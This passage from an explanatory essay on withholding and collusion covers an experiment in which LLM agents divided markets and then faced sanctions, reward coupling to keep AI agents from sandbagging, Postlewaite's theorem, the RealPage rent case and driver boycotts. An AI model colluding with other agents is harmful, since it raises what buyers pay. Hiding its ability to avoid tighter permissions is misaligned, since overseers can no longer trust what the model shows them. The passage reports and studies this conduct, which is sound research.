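- a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200
- suspension from the market for several rounds

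Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits to reduce their fines. Before every round, each agent read a notice of its current status and how to improve it.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was.

| Condition (90 runs each) | Average score | Severe runs |
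|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the aim of the sanctions as

chance of a sanction × loss from the sanction ≥ gain from colluding

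In this game, dividing the products can raise each firm's profit by $356 per round, to $1,800. A fine of 35% of that profit is $630, which deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 57% of the time. A fine of 100% of the profit has the same effect if the firm expects to pay it at least 20% of the time.

The threat alone was not enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It imposed 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. Suspending a firm in a market with two sellers has a drawback, because it leaves buyers with only one.

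These results are strong evidence that sanctions reduced market division, but they provide little evidence about withholding, because the score ignores total output. Suppose both firms in Lin and colleagues' game make 30 units of each product. Total output is then about 18% below the Nash level, and each firm earns $1,500, more than at the Nash equilibrium. But neither firm specialises and neither product has a dominant seller, so the score is 0. The program might still detect this, because one of its warning signs is that firms' outputs stay too similar. A better test would measure how much buyers received and what they paid.

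### Rewarding agents against each other

A developer can remove a single system's reason to sandbag by never tightening its permissions when it shows more ability. With two agents, the developer can also use each agent's behaviour to correct the other, which Bergemann and colleagues call coupling the agents' rewards.

Suppose two agents each decide how many hours to spend on the same kind of job. They both know the right number, but the developer does not. One agent prefers to spend two hours more than the right number, and the other prefers two hours fewer. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the hours it spends and the hours it prefers. If each chooses freely, their choices differ by four hours.

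Now the developer subtracts 4.5 × (difference in hours)² from each agent's reward. Each agent moves towards the other until moving further would lower its reward. They end up 0.4 hours apart, one 0.2 hours above the right number and the other 0.2 below. A heavier penalty brings both closer to the right number.

This works because the biases are equal and opposite, so the midpoint is the right answer. Bergemann and colleagues extend the method to unequal biases, provided that the developer knows exactly how one agent's bias depends on the other's. For example, the developer might know that whenever the first agent wants two hours too many, the second wants three too few. The remaining gap between their actions then reveals both biases, and the rewards can correct each agent separately. The size of each agent's error is

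η/2 × the difference between the two biases

where η is a number the developer chooses. The error shrinks towards zero as η does.

This works only if the developer knows a lot. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the agents' biases always point in opposite directions and that each agent can infer the other's bias from its own. They leave open how to couple rewards when the biases are not linked this way.

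Their assumptions exclude the case that matters most for withholding, in which both agents want to do too little. If both prefer to work two hours too few, they already agree and the penalty changes nothing. If the first prefers to work two hours too few and the second prefers one hour too few, the penalty in the example moves them to about 1.55 and 1.45 hours too few, so the second agent holds back more than it did before.

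### Hidden goods and destroyed goods

Andrew Postlewaite proved in *Manipulation via Endowments* (1979) that no rule for exchanging goods can always meet three conditions. The result must be efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Trade must be voluntary, so that nobody ends up worse off than without it. The rule must also ensure that nobody can gain by hiding goods and using them later.

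Destroyed goods are different. Postlewaite showed that some efficient, voluntary rules never reward a trader for destroying what they own.

In the example with apples and pears, Alice traded at market prices and gained by throwing away half of her 20 apples. Suppose she and Bob, who has 10 pears, instead pool everything they bring and split it equally. Because they have the same tastes, this division is efficient, and both prefer it to having only one kind of fruit.

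| What Alice does | At market prices, she ends with | With an equal split, she ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Brings all 20 apples | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 apples, 5 pears |
| Destroys 10 apples | 5 apples, 5 pears | 5 apples, 5 pears |
| Hides 10 apples | 15 apples, 5 pears | 15 apples, 5 pears |

Under the equal split, Alice no longer gains by destroying apples, but she can still gain by hiding them, because she keeps everything she hides and gets only half of what she brings to the pool. Someone who brings far more than the other could also lose by taking part, so people won't always join an equal split voluntarily.

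Other rules can prevent hiding in some cases, but Postlewaite's theorem means that none can prevent it in every case. A similar conflict arises in the line of seven kidney patients, where one of the hospitals could always gain by hiding pairs.

A designer therefore has to give something up. Requiring participants to offer their capacity makes participation less voluntary. Inspections can make goods harder to hide, but they take resources. The designer can also accept some inefficiency, which may be small in practice, as Ashlagi and Roth found for large kidney exchanges.

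How much an owner keeps by withholding depends on the good. A driver who stays offline for an hour can't sell that hour later, but the owner of a full battery who withholds electricity today can sell it tomorrow.

### RealPage and empty flats

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the US Department of Justice says RealPage used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents and designed the software to align their prices.

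In the summary of its case, the government mentions vacancies only indirectly, alleging that landlords who used the software came to manage occupancy in similar ways. Renters who brought private lawsuits alleged that landlords deliberately left flats empty for a time, accepting fewer tenants in return for higher rents. They also alleged that landlords used RealPage's information to stagger lease renewals so that too many flats would not come onto the market at once.

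RealPage denies any wrongdoing and says that its use of landlords' data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

Vacancies alone could not settle the dispute. Suppose a landlord with 100 flats can fill 97 of them at $1,500 a month or 95 at $1,600. The higher rent brings in $152,000 instead of $145,500, so the landlord gains by leaving two more flats empty, even without cooperating with anyone. To show that the software caused joint withholding, the renters would need evidence that landlords accepted more vacancies because they expected their competitors to do the same.

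In May 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement that ended the government's case against RealPage, so the government never had to prove its allegations against the company at trial (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). LivCor, one of the landlords, later received a final consent judgment too (*Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, Mealey's, 2026).

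The settlement is meant to stop landlords from coordinating rents while leaving each free to set its own. With limited exceptions, RealPage can't use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It can still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The company must stop surveying landlords for confidential information to use in recommending rents or occupancy levels, and must let landlords reject its recommendations. A monitor will oversee compliance for three years.

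These terms make it harder for landlords to coordinate through the software, but they don't stop a large landlord from leaving flats empty on its own. If RealPage is right that the data help landlords fill their flats, the terms could also leave some flats empty for longer.

### When contractors refuse work together

The public has little sympathy for landlords who limit supply together but more for drivers who do so to raise their pay, and people disagree about whether to call the drivers' conduct manipulation or fair bargaining.

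Those who call it manipulation point out that the drivers are independent businesses. Competing businesses can't normally agree to hold back supply until the price rises, and passengers pay more whether the drivers are rich or poor. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington who defended people too poor to pay refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing.

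On the other view, the drivers sell their labour to a company that sets the pay on its own. An employee can join a strike, and it seems unfair to deny the same power to people who do similar work without an employee's protections. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled that competition law did not prevent jockeys in Puerto Rico, who were independent contractors, from refusing to race in a pay dispute. That year, the European Commission also issued guidelines that allow self-employed people who work alone, including those on digital platforms, to bargain collectively over their working conditions.

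The economic case depends partly on how much power the platform has. If drivers have many other ways to earn a living, a joint refusal mainly raises fares and reduces the number of rides. If they have few, the platform may be keeping pay, and therefore the number of drivers, below the competitive level. A joint demand for higher pay can then raise drivers' earnings and attract more drivers.

Honesty matters too. The members of #DeclineNow publicly refused orders below $7, and DoorDash could see every refusal. The drivers at Reagan National logged off so that the software would treat them as unavailable while they waited for the fare to rise. Someone can defend #DeclineNow's right to bargain and still object to the airport drivers' method. The airport drivers could reply that they have a right to log off, and that the platform chose to base its fares on how many of them were online.

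The argument that joint refusals are fair bargaining depends on the participants living on their pay, so it would not apply to a company that ran 160 driverless cars and took some of them offline to raise fares. But US law against price-fixing would not apply to the company either, because that law requires an agreement between separate parties and the company could act alone.
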